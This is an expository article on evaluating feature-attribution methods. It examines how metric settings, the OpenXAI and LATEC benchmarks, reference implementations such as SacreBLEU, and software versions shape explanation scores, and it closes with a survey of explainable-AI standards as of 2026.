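Two studies from 2026 restrict the evaluator instead. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for the image model VMamba, fixed the mean color as its main replacement before the final test on 1,000 images. It then repeated the test with blur on the same attributions. The new method beat a version of Integrated Gradients in both tests. Fixing the replacement in advance prevents the authors from choosing it after seeing the results. The second test shows that the win doesn't depend on one replacement, although two are far fewer than the 11 that Picard and colleagues tried.

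*DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that read documents, lists the settings of all its metrics in a table. It also uses the same baselines for the metrics as for the attributions, which avoids the mismatch that distorted infidelity in the two-feature example. Even with these careful settings, the monotonicity and infidelity scores hardly distinguished between any of the methods on one of its tasks.

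### Why default settings are not enough

The Quantus developers advise against treating settings as universal. They warn that researchers designed most metrics for image classification and that the settings should change with the task and the data. This advice conflicts with the simplest rule, which is for everyone to use the default settings. That rule would stop evaluators from trying several settings and reporting the most flattering one.

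By default, Faithfulness Correlation removes 224 pixels at a time by turning them black. That is 0.4% of a typical ImageNet input but 29% of an MNIST digit, so the same setting tests the two datasets very differently. Black also suits photographs better than digits, because most of a digit's background is already black and removing those pixels changes nothing, however much importance an attribution assigns them.

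Tabular data may have too few features to remove the default number at a time. The loan model, for example, has only three. *VARSHAP* (2025), which tests a new attribution method on datasets including one on Parkinson's disease, removes six features at a time. Although tables have no colors, it keeps Quantus's "black" and "uniform" replacements.

The uniform replacement can give badly wrong results on a table. According to Stassin and colleagues, the program draws a value between the lowest and highest numbers in the input. This is reasonable for an image, because all pixels share one scale. The original loan applicant's numbers are 6 for income, 20 for history and 1 for missed payments, so every replacement would fall between 1 and 20 and average 10.5. Replacing the single missed payment would, on average, give the applicant 10.5 missed payments and lower the logit by 14.25. Replacing income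 would raise the logit by 2.25 on average, because the average replacement is a higher income. An attribution that ranks missed payments as the strongest reason for approval would therefore score well on the test.

A sensible default for tabular data would need a separate replacement value for each feature, such as its average in the training data. Someone would still have to choose between that average and zero, and in the first loan example this choice alone determined whether the gradient or gradient × input won.

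## Benchmarks that fix data, models and metrics: OpenXAI and LATEC

A benchmark fixes the trained model, data and settings that a toolkit leaves to its users, so everyone explains the same predictions and runs the same scoring code. A gap between two scores should then come only from the explanations or from chance. OpenXAI, released in June 2022, is a benchmark for tabular data, such as loan applications, and has public leaderboards.

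### What the benchmark contains

The developers trained two models on each dataset and published the weights. One is a logistic regression, which works like the loan model, and the other is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. The first version had six datasets, and the developers added the two medical ones later that year. The last two columns give each model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Logistic regression | Neural network |
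|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| HELOC (home equity credit lines) | 9,871 | 23 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| COMPAS (defendants on bail) | 18,876 | 7 | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 13 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 768 | 9 | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 4,240 | 16 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

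The benchmark includes six attribution methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. It also fixes their settings, such as 500 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and the mean as the starting point for Integrated Gradients. A random baseline assigns random numbers to show what an explanation can score by luck.

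OpenXAI has eleven metrics. Six compare an attribution with one assumed to be correct, two measure how the output changes when features are perturbed, and three measure stability. The first version listed 22 because it also treated the gap in each score between groups, such as men and women, as a fairness metric. A method that explains predictions equally badly for both groups has no gap, so a good fairness score means little without the underlying scores.

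To enter a leaderboard, researchers run their method on the supplied data and models, compute the metrics, and submit the scores with their code. The developers planned to check each submission before adding it.

### Agreement with a known answer

Feature agreement is the share of an attribution's K most important features that are also among the K most important in the correct explanation:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-K lists) / K

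Rank agreement is stricter, since a feature must also hold the same position in both lists:

rank agreement = (number of top-K positions with the same feature in both lists) / K

Two more metrics also require the signs to match. The last two compare whole rankings, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

All six need a correct explanation, which the benchmark's appendix defines as the coefficients of the logistic regression. In the loan model, missed payments have the largest coefficient by absolute value, followed by income and then history.

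The gradient ranks the features in exactly this order, so it gets the maximum score. Gradient × input ranks history first, income second and missed payments third. Its rank correlation with the "correct" explanation is −1, the worst possible, although it gives every feature's contribution exactly. With K = 2, its feature agreement and rank agreement are both 0.5, because only income appears in both top-two lists and it is second in each.

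A rate attribution therefore matches the answer key by construction, while a contribution attribution can match it only by coincidence. If the answer key were weight × (value − mean), contribution attributions would score high instead. Both keys describe the model correctly, but the first measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output relative to its mean.

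The coefficients are also the same for every applicant, so a method could ignore the applicant, return the coefficients each time and get a perfect score. Missed payments would be the top feature even for someone who has never missed one. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to show what would change the prediction fastest, but odd if it is meant to show why this person got this prediction.

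### Two kinds of attribution on German Credit

The latest version's results for the German Credit logistic regression split along this line:

| Attribution method | Rank agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| LIME | 0.837 | 0.026 |
| Gradient × input | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| SHAP | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.011 |

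PGI measures how much the output changes when noise disturbs the important features, and higher is better. SHAP scores barely better than random numbers on rank agreement, but as well as the gradient on PGI.

Integrated Gradients is in the top group because the developers turned off its final multiplication, so it produces rates. With the multiplication on, it would give weight × (value − mean) on a linear model and lose its perfect score of 1.000. Captum leaves the multiplication on by default, so running Integrated Gradients there with default settings gives a different kind of explanation from the one the benchmark scored.

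LIME's coefficients also estimate rates here, while SHAP estimates contributions. Sampling error can't be the main reason for SHAP's low rank agreement, even though SHAP uses only 50 samples, which is few for 20 features, because gradient × input involves no sampling and does just as badly.

### The synthetic data generator

The benchmark also has a generator meant to provide a correct explanation for each data point. It works as follows:

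1. Pick one of ten clusters at random and draw 20 feature values around its center.
2. Multiply the features by that cluster's own weights, about three quarters of which are zero, and convert the total to a probability.
3. Label the point 1 if its probability is above the median, and 0 otherwise.

A cluster's weights are supposed to be the correct explanation for all its points. The developers offer a proof that the most accurate possible model would follow these weights if the features are independent and the clusters are far apart. But the trained models are 83% and 92% accurate, so the proof doesn't cover them. The logistic regression can't follow the weights because it has one weight per feature, and the generator has ten per feature.

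Even a perfect model would have to use some features whose weight is zero. The third cluster, for example, is centered at 6 on the third feature and at 0 on all the others. A model has to use the third feature to tell which cluster a point belongs to, whatever the feature's weight in that cluster. If the weight is zero, nudging the feature slightly wouldn't change the prediction much, but setting the feature to zero could move the point out of its cluster. The generator's answer key therefore also favors rates.

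The published scores don't seem to be based on this answer key. The gradient's ranking matches the "correct" one perfectly on the synthetic logistic regression, which would be impossible if the correct ranking varied among ten clusters. The results for neural networks include no agreement scores, so the benchmark's "ground truth" covers only models simple enough to read directly.

### PGI and PGU

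The other two faithfulness metrics need no answer key. PGI stands for "prediction gap on important feature perturbation" and PGU is its counterpart for unimportant features:

PGI = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], where x′ is x with noise added to the top K features

PGU = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ], where x′ is x with noise added to all the other features

Here f is the predicted probability. A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. In the loan example with K = 1, PGI for the gradient adds noise to missed payments, and PGU adds noise to income and history.

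DFKI's online catalogue groups metrics that perturb features according to the explanation, and separates those that use a fixed number of features from those that add features step by step. The benchmark's documentation describes both designs, with the area under a curve over every number of features K in one passage and all scores using the top 25% of features in another.

The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 for every continuous feature. (For discrete features, a separate setting flips 3% of values.) On a linear model, we can work out which ranking this test rewards. If S is the set of disturbed features, w their weights and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the output changes by the sum of w × noise over S. This sum is itself Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ√(Σw²), so the average size of the change is

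σ × √(2/π) × √(Σw²) ≈ 0.8σ√(Σw²)

As in the deletion test with random noise, the best ranking doesn't depend on the feature values. Choosing the features with the largest weights, as the gradient does, gives the highest possible PGI. The benchmark measures changes in probability rather than in the logit, but the best ranking is the same because a larger change in the logit in a given direction always means a larger change in probability.

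Replacing features with a baseline instead gives higher scores to explanations that measure contributions, as in the first deletion test. The table compares the two kinds of perturbation for the loan applicant. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, the baseline is zero, and the model output is the logit. Higher scores are better.

| Perturbation | Gradient × input | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, top feature | 0.16 | 1.20 |
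| Noise, top two features | 0.43 | 1.26 |
| Zero, top feature | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Zero, top two features | 7.0 | 1.5 |

Changing the perturbation from noise to zeros turns the gradient's easy win into an easy loss. The infidelity metric showed a similar reversal, but the program's form of I caused that one.

The noise is the same size for every feature, so the best ranking depends on the features' units, just as rates do. The metric's results therefore depend on how the benchmark scales its features before training.

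### The HELOC results

HELOC is the clearest test of this argument, because all 23 of its features are continuous. The latest version gives these scores for the logistic regression:

| Attribution | Rank agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.039 |

The gradient would have perfect rank agreement on any dataset, because the gradient of the predicted probability is p(1 − p) times the coefficients, where p is the probability. That multiplier is the same positive number for every feature, so it can't change the features' order.

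Random numbers should put the right feature in a given position about once in 23 tries, or 0.043, close to the observed 0.046. SHAP's rank agreement is slightly lower, but its PGI is higher than that of random numbers. Rank agreement counts only exact positions, whereas PGI depends on which features are in the top group. Swapping the first and second features makes both positions wrong but leaves PGI for the top two unchanged. Contributions also depend partly on the weights, so SHAP's top group tends to include more heavily weighted features than a random choice would.

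On a linear model, the two columns measure nearly the same thing, since one compares the ranking with the model's weights and the other gives a better score when the ranking puts the largest weights first. They are therefore not independent evidence that the gradient is more faithful than SHAP.

On a nonlinear model, the same reasoning holds approximately if the noise is small enough that the model is almost linear over that range. The neural network for Adult Income fits this pattern, with a PGI of 0.230 for the gradient, 0.071 for gradient × input and 0.069 for random numbers. German Credit is an exception, with 0.065 for gradient × input and 0.056 for the gradient, but the standard errors of 0.004 make this gap too small to be sure of.

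### How the scores changed between versions

PGI didn't always favor the gradient. These are the PGI scores for the COMPAS logistic regression in three versions of the results:

| Attribution method | June 2022 | Conference version, 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.148 | 0.035 | 0.058 |
| LIME | 0.108 | 0.026 | 0.058 |
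| Gradient × input | 0.129 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.128 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Random | 0.116 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

In the first version of OpenXAI, from June 2022, SmoothGrad ranked first, gradient × input and SHAP came next, and the gradient did worse than random numbers. In the latest version, all four rate attributions tie for first place, and gradient × input and SHAP are barely ahead of random numbers. On the Adult Income neural network, the PGI of gradient × input was twice that of the gradient in the first version (0.58 against 0.29), but is less than a third of it in the latest.

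The early scores are inconsistent. PGI depends only on how an attribution ranks the features. In June 2022, the gradient and SmoothGrad both had perfect rank correlations with the coefficients on HELOC, so they should have had the same PGI, but they scored 0.131 and 0.177. Gradient × input scored 0.135, slightly above the gradient, although no ranking can beat that of the coefficients on a linear model with equal noise.

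The treatment of signs could explain this. If the program dropped signs for the agreement metrics but kept them for PGI, the gradient's negative features would fall to the bottom of its PGI ranking, however influential they were. SmoothGrad would be unaffected if its attributions had already lost their signs. Its sign agreement on HELOC was 0.274 with a standard error of 0.00, which is consistent with only positive attributions, because the share of matching signs would then be the same for every applicant. If this is right, SmoothGrad's early success came from a programming choice. In the latest results, the three methods with identical rankings have identical scores, as the formula predicts.

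The size of the scores also changed between the June 2022 version and the conference version. The HELOC scores for PGI fell to a little over a quarter of their earlier values, although both versions list the same noise settings. A researcher who follows those settings can't tell which scores to expect.

Feature agreement changed too. In the first version, a perfect attribution scored 0.957 (22/23) on HELOC, 0.900 (9/10) on Give Me Some Credit and 0.857 (6/7) on COMPAS. The program seems to have measured the area under a curve from K = 1 to the number of features, d, and then divided by d. A curve with a constant height of 1 has an area of d − 1, so the maximum score depended on d. As a result, LIME's imperfect explanations on HELOC scored higher, at 0.932, than perfect ones on COMPAS.

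The latest version gives perfect attributions a score of 1.000. Its scores for random numbers suggest that it averages over the top K features, with K running from 1 to about a quarter of the features. The Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features, so random numbers should match on average 10% of the top one, 20% of the top two and 30% of the top three. The mean of these is 0.2, close to the reported score of 0.197.

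### Stability

Relative input stability, one of the stability metrics, divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. The score is the logarithm of the largest such ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. If both change by the same percentage, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. A negative score means that the explanation changes proportionally less than the input.

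OpenXAI's leaderboards treat values closer to zero as better, so on the German Credit logistic regression SHAP comes first with −0.230 and SmoothGrad last with −4.780. The latest version of the results treats lower values as better, which would reverse the order of the six methods. Lower is the more sensible choice, because the leaderboards' rule would rank the benchmark's own "correct" explanation, the coefficients of the linear model, last. Those coefficients never change, so they have a ratio of 0 and a logarithm of minus infinity.

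The scores also changed. On the HELOC logistic regression, SmoothGrad went from −3.72 in the first version to 10.00 in the latest, while the gradient went only from 2.12 to 2.75. In the latest version, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME, which all rely on random sampling, score between 9.6 and 10.1, and the other three methods score below 3. If two almost identical inputs get different random samples, their explanations differ slightly, and dividing that difference by the tiny change in the input produces a huge ratio. The metric may therefore mostly reflect whether a method uses random sampling. Using the same random samples for both inputs would test this.

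### The state of the leaderboards

The OpenXAI website still invites submissions, but its leaderboards appear inactive. They list only the original six methods, with scores from June 2022, and no entries from outside researchers. They lack the two medical datasets and the revised scores. They also leave out the random attributions, so visitors can't see that some methods score no better than chance.

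Some of the entries are wrong or in the wrong column:

- For the HELOC logistic regression, the leaderboard has the PGI and PGU scores the wrong way around. LIME appears to have the best PGI (0.156) and SmoothGrad the worst (0.054). In the June 2022 results, SmoothGrad had the best PGI (0.177) and LIME the worst (0.104). The text published with those results also named LIME as the most faithful method on HELOC, in line with the leaderboard and against its own table.
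- For the German Credit logistic regression, the row for gradient × input repeats that method's scores from the synthetic dataset. Its feature agreement appears as 0.785 instead of 0.126.
- For the neural networks, two of the three stability metrics have swapped columns.

These mistakes are easy to fix, but they matter more on a leaderboard than in one team's experiment, because everyone who relies on the leaderboard repeats them. Fixed data and models make them easy to find, because anyone can compare the published tables cell by cell, which is impossible when each study uses its own model.

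### Conflicts between metrics in LATEC

Visitors can sort OpenXAI's leaderboards by any metric, so the leaderboards don't settle which metric should determine the ranking. LATEC, a 2024 benchmark, studies this problem on a larger scale, scoring 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds. It covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. All the scores come from one framework, so differences between toolkits can't explain disagreements between metrics.

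LATEC's developers concluded that conflicts between metrics create a high risk of unreliable rankings. If a study uses only one or two metrics, the method it ranks first may rank poorly on others. They therefore propose ranking the methods on many metrics and combining the ranks. With ranks, a metric with scores in the thousands counts no more than one with scores between 0 and 1. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, ranked highest.

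Combining ranks limits the effect of one unusual metric, but it doesn't help if many metrics share a bias. In the June 2022 scores for the COMPAS logistic regression, for example, the gradient beats gradient × input on all six agreement metrics but loses on PGI and PGU. If every metric counts equally, the gradient wins 6 to 2. But all six agreement metrics compare the attribution with the same coefficients, so agreement with those coefficients is counted six times. If the agreement metrics count as one and PGI and PGU together count as another, the result is a tie.

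A combined ranking also hides the reason for a conflict. Gradient × input can have a poor average rank because it is a bad explanation or because most of the metrics give higher scores to rates. These cases call for different responses, and a user can tell them apart only by checking each metric's score and what that metric perturbs or compares.

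## Reference implementations and what a score must be reported with

A benchmark makes scores comparable on its own data and models, but most researchers want to evaluate explanations of their own models. They could still compare results if everyone computed a metric with one agreed program, called a reference implementation. Language technology has two well-documented cases.

### BLEU

BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human translation, called the reference. The score depends on how the program splits text into words. For example, "rich text" in the translation matches "rich-text" in the reference only if the program splits hyphenated compounds.

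Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations in 12 language directions with three common ways of preparing the text. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 1 point and reached 1.8, which is more than many papers gained from a new method. Readers can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed amount, because its direction varies by language. The official scheme of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) raised the German-to-English score from 31.2 to 33.0 compared with a popular alternative, but lowered the English-to-Czech score from 20.7 to 20.1.

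Other choices also affected BLEU scores. Adding a second reference translation raised one English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Papers often left out such details, and Post could not fully determine how BLEU was computed in four of seven influential papers.

Post's solution was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the reference text itself, so users never prepare it, and splits words the way WMT does. It also prints a short string of codes, such as `tok.13a` for WMT's word splitting, for authors to copy into their papers.

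The string records the treatment of capitals, the languages, the number of references, the smoothing method, the test set, the word-splitting scheme and the program's version. The test set needs recording because the 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

Two research groups with matching strings can compare their scores. Post recommended WMT's scheme because it kept new scores compatible with the conference's results. That is a reason to agree on the scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme measures translation quality best. Post explicitly set aside the question of how well BLEU approximates human judgment, which researchers continued to debate. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reexamined how researchers test automatic translation metrics, and *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined the evaluations in 769 papers.

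### MMLU

MMLU tests language models with four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face noticed that the model LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the test: the original code, Stanford's HELM and the EleutherAI Harness, which the leaderboard used.

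| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B ranks third with the first two programs and first with the Harness. Falcon-7B scores close to 0.25 with the original code, about what guessing would score, but beats LLaMA-7B with the Harness.

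The programs used slightly different prompt wording and different methods for reading a model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word.

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM takes whatever the model would write next. If that is some unrelated word, the answer is wrong, even if the correct letter was the most probable of the four.
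- The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

The developers then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard's models. This made the leaderboard comparable with published results, but it did not settle the best way to read a model's answer, which Hugging Face called a tricky question. Restricting the model to four letters gives it a hint and may make weak models look better than they are. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for closed models.

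### A model entry for one infidelity score

Explanation metrics have no equivalent of SacreBLEU, which reports each BLEU score with a short string recording its settings. They would need a longer string, because BLEU compares two texts, while infidelity depends on the model, the attribution and the perturbation. Captum lets users write their own perturbation as code, which no short string can record. Recording the settings also matters more for explanation metrics, since an extra point of BLEU is a few percent of a typical score, whereas the infidelity of one explanation differed by a factor of about 20,000 between programs.

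Le and colleagues ask researchers to report the toolkit's version and all the metric's settings along with its name. They write that comparisons between papers are meaningless without this information. They also ask toolkit developers to state the settings that each metric's original paper recommends, and to check their code against other toolkits and the original implementation.

The table applies this advice to one score, the infidelity of the SHAP explanation of the loan applicant. The score is 5.84, and lower is better. The last column of each row gives the score when only that row is changed.

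| Item | Entry | Score after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Infidelity, as defined by Yeh and colleagues in 2019 | |
| Software | Name and version of the toolkit and of the libraries it relies on | |
| Model and input | Loan model; income 6, history 20, missed payments 1 | |
| Attribution | SHAP, measured from the average applicant: 1, 0.4, −0.75 | |
| Processing | Signs kept, no normalization | 7.34 if signs are dropped |
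| Model output | Logit | 0.21 for the probability |
| Perturbation | Each feature replaced once, on its own | 13.68 if replaced in pairs |
| Replacement value | Zero | 0 for the average applicant's values |
| Form of I | Mask | 8.52 for the difference |
| Scaling factor β | Not applied | 2.74 if applied |
| Random draws | None | |
| Control | An all-zero attribution scores 9.08 | |
| Check | Score from the original code on the same perturbations | |

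A reader can reproduce the score by setting each feature to zero in turn. The logit falls by 3 for income and by 4 for history, and rises by 1.5 for missed payments. The attribution predicts falls of 1 and 0.4 and a rise of 0.75. The errors are 2, 3.6 and 0.75, and the mean of their squares is 5.84.

The infidelity score of 5.84 comes from a mismatch in baselines. SHAP's attribution is measured relative to the average applicant, while the test replaces features with zero. When both use the same values, the score is 0, the best possible. A reader who saw only the score, without the rest of the entry, might conclude that SHAP had explained the prediction badly.

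The control, an attribution that predicts no change, scores 9.08, so this attribution removes only about a third of the error. The check's number needs a comment explaining that the original code applies β and should therefore return 2.74 here if its other settings match. Without that comment, a reader could mistake the difference for a bug.

### Why the version number matters

Quantus replaced its default normalization in version 0.3.0. If the old function, `normalise_by_negative`, divided positive attributions by the largest positive value and negative ones by the absolute value of the most negative, it would change the loan applicant's gradient × input attributions from 3, 4 and −1.5 to 0.75, 1 and −1. The new default divides all three by 4, which gives 0.75, 1 and −0.375. A metric that then takes absolute values would have tied missed payments with history for first place under the old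 default, but ranks them last under the new one.

The release notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces list several other corrections that could alter scores:

- Version 0.1.6 fixed an error in the "uniform" replacement and another in how the program created patches.
- Version 0.3.2 fixed a problem with blurring selected pixels, in addition to the errors in IROF.
- Version 0.4.4 resolved problems with softmax, the step that converts logits to probabilities, for PyTorch models.

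Before version 0.2.0, users of the library passed all the settings in one list, and a misspelled name could go unnoticed. Someone who typed `n_perturb_sample` instead of `n_perturb_samples` could have got the default number of perturbations and reported a different one. Since version 0.2.0, a misspelled name stops the program with an error. A score from an earlier version may therefore not match the settings reported with it, even if the author copied them correctly.

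Anyone who knows the version number can install the same release and run the old code. This matters most for version 0.6.0, which removed the older implementations of the five metrics it sped up. A release number is not enough when developers change a program between releases, so Hugging Face identified each MMLU program by its commit, a code that marks one exact state of the source files.

### Tests for an implementation

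A program can record all its settings and still compute the metric wrongly. Linear models are a good first test because we can work out the correct score by hand. For the loan model, the gradient paired with differences must score exactly 0 whatever the perturbation. Gradient × input paired with a mask must score 0 when the replacement value is zero. The test also needs a case with a bad score, since a program that always returned 0 would pass the first two cases. Gradient × input wrongly paired with differences is one such case, and it should score about 2,000.

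The test needs at least two applicants. BEExAI's regression code drops the sign of the observed change. It would pass with the original applicant, whose logit of 1.5 is higher than the −4 of an all-zero applicant, but fail with an applicant whose logit is below −4. InterpretDL's reuse of stored output changes would also show up only with a second applicant.

A second test multiplies the attribution by 10. If an attribution predicts every change exactly, k times that attribution has errors of (k − 1)Δ, and its infidelity without β is

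(k − 1)² × E[Δ²]

For the loan applicant, E[Δ²] is 9.08, so ten times the gradient should score 81 × 9.08, or about 736. The result reveals how the program treats scale:

| Treatment of scale | Gradient | Ten times the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 736 |
| β | 0 | 0 |
| Division by the largest attribution | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Both β and normalization make the score independent of the explanation's scale, but normalization also worsens the score of a perfect explanation. A test that checks only whether the score stays the same after rescaling the explanation can't distinguish between the two methods.

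The third test uses a random attribution, which the Quantus guidelines recommend as a control for checking a metric. With a linear model, it can also check the program, because we can calculate the average score of random numbers. Suppose each feature's attribution is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test masks one feature at a time. Without β, the average infidelity is E[Δ²] + 1, or 10.08 for the loan applicant. This is worse than the all-zero attribution's score because the random predictions add error.

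Random numbers score better with β because the program rescales them to fit the observed changes, and three random numbers fit three changes partly by luck. On average they account for a third of E[Δ²], which leaves a score of 6.06. With 784 pixels changed one at a time, luck would account for only 1/784 of it. A scaled score based on few perturbations therefore needs to be reported with a random control, so that readers can tell how much of the score is luck.

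The control's score also differs between metrics. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes a metric called AXE, on which an uninformative explanation scores about 0.5. On PGI, one of OpenXAI's metrics, it scores about 0. The best possible score is 1 on both, so a score of 0.5 is about the same as the control's on AXE but about halfway between the control's and the best possible score on PGI.

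A program can pass all three tests and still contain errors. Testing on a linear model with three features never runs the code that cuts images into patches or blurs them, and Quantus's developers found mistakes in those parts. Linear models also hide the effect of the perturbation's size, so two programs could agree on every test and then rank explanations of a photograph differently. The tests also can't detect when a user pairs the wrong kind of attribution with a perturbation.

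The metric may also fail when the code is correct. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* reports that PGI and PGU had an error rate of 50% in its tests, against 0% for AXE. The paper promotes AXE, so the comparison needs independent replication, but debugging would not fix a fault in the definition of PGI.

### Checking PyXAI against an independent tool

Some explanations make a claim that another program can prove or disprove. PyXAI is a library that explains predictions from decision trees and models that combine many trees. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say in *PyXAI* that its explanations are faithful because the library derives them from the model itself.

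*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) formally defines the two kinds of explanation that the library produces. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the other features stay the same. Both sets must be minimal, so no feature can be removed without losing that property.

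A logic solver can check an abductive explanation by searching for an input that has the same values for the listed features but gets a different prediction. It either finds one, which refutes the explanation, or proves that none exists. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used logical reasoning to assess explanations from methods that offer no guarantees. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva examined PyXAI, a library that does offer guarantees, and reported many incorrect explanations.

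PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and acknowledged one bug. A random forest predicts by letting its trees vote, and PyXAI mishandled ties. Suppose a forest of four trees rejects an applicant when the vote is 2–2, but the explainer counts a tie as approval. The explainer would then accept a set of features that guarantees only two votes for approval, although the forest could still reject the applicant. The developers corrected the rule, and they think such cases are uncommon and become rarer with more trees.

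They attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a medication if the patient is

- over 5 and no older than 30, or
- over 5 and unvaccinated.

The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. By the critics' definition, the only minimal explanation is "age = 25", because a 25-year-old gets approval with or without the vaccine. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions inside the trees, so it returns both "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The critics' check rejects the second because it mentions vaccination, which isn't needed once the age is fixed at 25. But the second explanation is true, and it covers patients that "age = 25" leaves out, such as an unvaccinated 50-year-old.

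The developers make a similar case for contrastive explanations. By the critics' definition, "age" is a contrastive explanation because a different age could change the prediction. But the patient can't tell from it which ages would change the prediction, and 26 would not. PyXAI instead gives two changes that would: an age of 5 or less, or an age over 30 together with vaccination.

Some of the remaining errors depend on whether PyXAI uses a "domain theory", a set of rules about how the conditions relate, such as that anyone over 30 is also over 5. The developers say that two wrong explanations shown by the critics disappear when this option is on. A report of the library's accuracy should therefore state whether the domain theory was on.

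Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since each has spent years developing its own definitions. The tie-breaking error is the best-supported finding, because the developers agreed that it produced incorrect explanations. The independent check found it in a library promoted mainly for its correctness, and Marques-Silva is right that formal guarantees matter only if someone can check the software for bugs. But the check could settle only cases where both sides agreed on what the program should compute. Any comparison of a toolkit's infidelity scores with those from the original code has the same limit, because a difference may come from a bug or from β.

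PyXAI's *Release Notes* show another reason to record the versions of supporting libraries as well as the toolkit's. Version 1.1.1 contains the fixes made in response to the critics. Version 2.0.0 corrected a separate problem with XGBoost, a popular library for training tree models. After version 1.7.3, XGBoost changed how it stores the starting value added to every prediction, which caused older versions of PyXAI to give incorrect predictions and explanations. The same release of PyXAI could therefore give correct or incorrect results depending on which version of XGBoost was installed.

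### Formal standards in 2026

Researchers adopted SacreBLEU without any official body requiring it. Standards organizations could prescribe an explanation metric in the same detail, but none of the main standards on explainable AI appears to do so.

The closest international document is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification published in September 2025 that gives guidance on choosing explanation methods. It defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behavior. Its contents list shows about two pages on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, but neither the list nor the scope names a metric. Its only required companion document covers AI terminology, so it doesn't refer users elsewhere for a binding formula.

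The engineering association IEEE has a published guide and an unfinished standard. The guide, IEEE 2894, was approved in February 2024, and IEEE lists "performance evaluation of XAI" (explainable AI) among its topics. An abstract of the draft guide on StandICT.eu, a site that tracks standards, describes this evaluation as measuring accuracy, privacy and security. It doesn't list faithfulness, unless "accuracy" is meant to include it.

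The unfinished standard, P2976, would set requirements that a system must meet to count as partially or fully explainable. IEEE first approved the project in February 2021 (IEEE, *Standard for XAI*, 2021), with an end date of December 2025. It approved the project again in November 2025 under a new title, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Checking whether a system meets these requirements would need some way to measure explainability, so P2976 is the most likely of these documents to eventually specify a computation.

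The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, reports that as of July 2026 their joint AI committee had published 18 standards and was developing 35 more. The major ones it lists include drafts on transparency, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision, but none has explanation metrics in its title. The international list is similar. It includes a draft on measuring the performance of classifiers and a published series on the robustness of neural networks, so standards bodies are willing to tackle measurement in related areas.

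The transparency standard *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) describes a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. The draft transparency standard for the AI Act offers terminology, requirements and guidance for organizations that put AI systems on the market, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A company could meet a requirement to disclose how it evaluates explanations without using the same metric as its competitors.

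The European drafts are still changing. The public could comment on the human oversight standard until October 7, 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). After each standard is published, the European Commission reviews it before deciding whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

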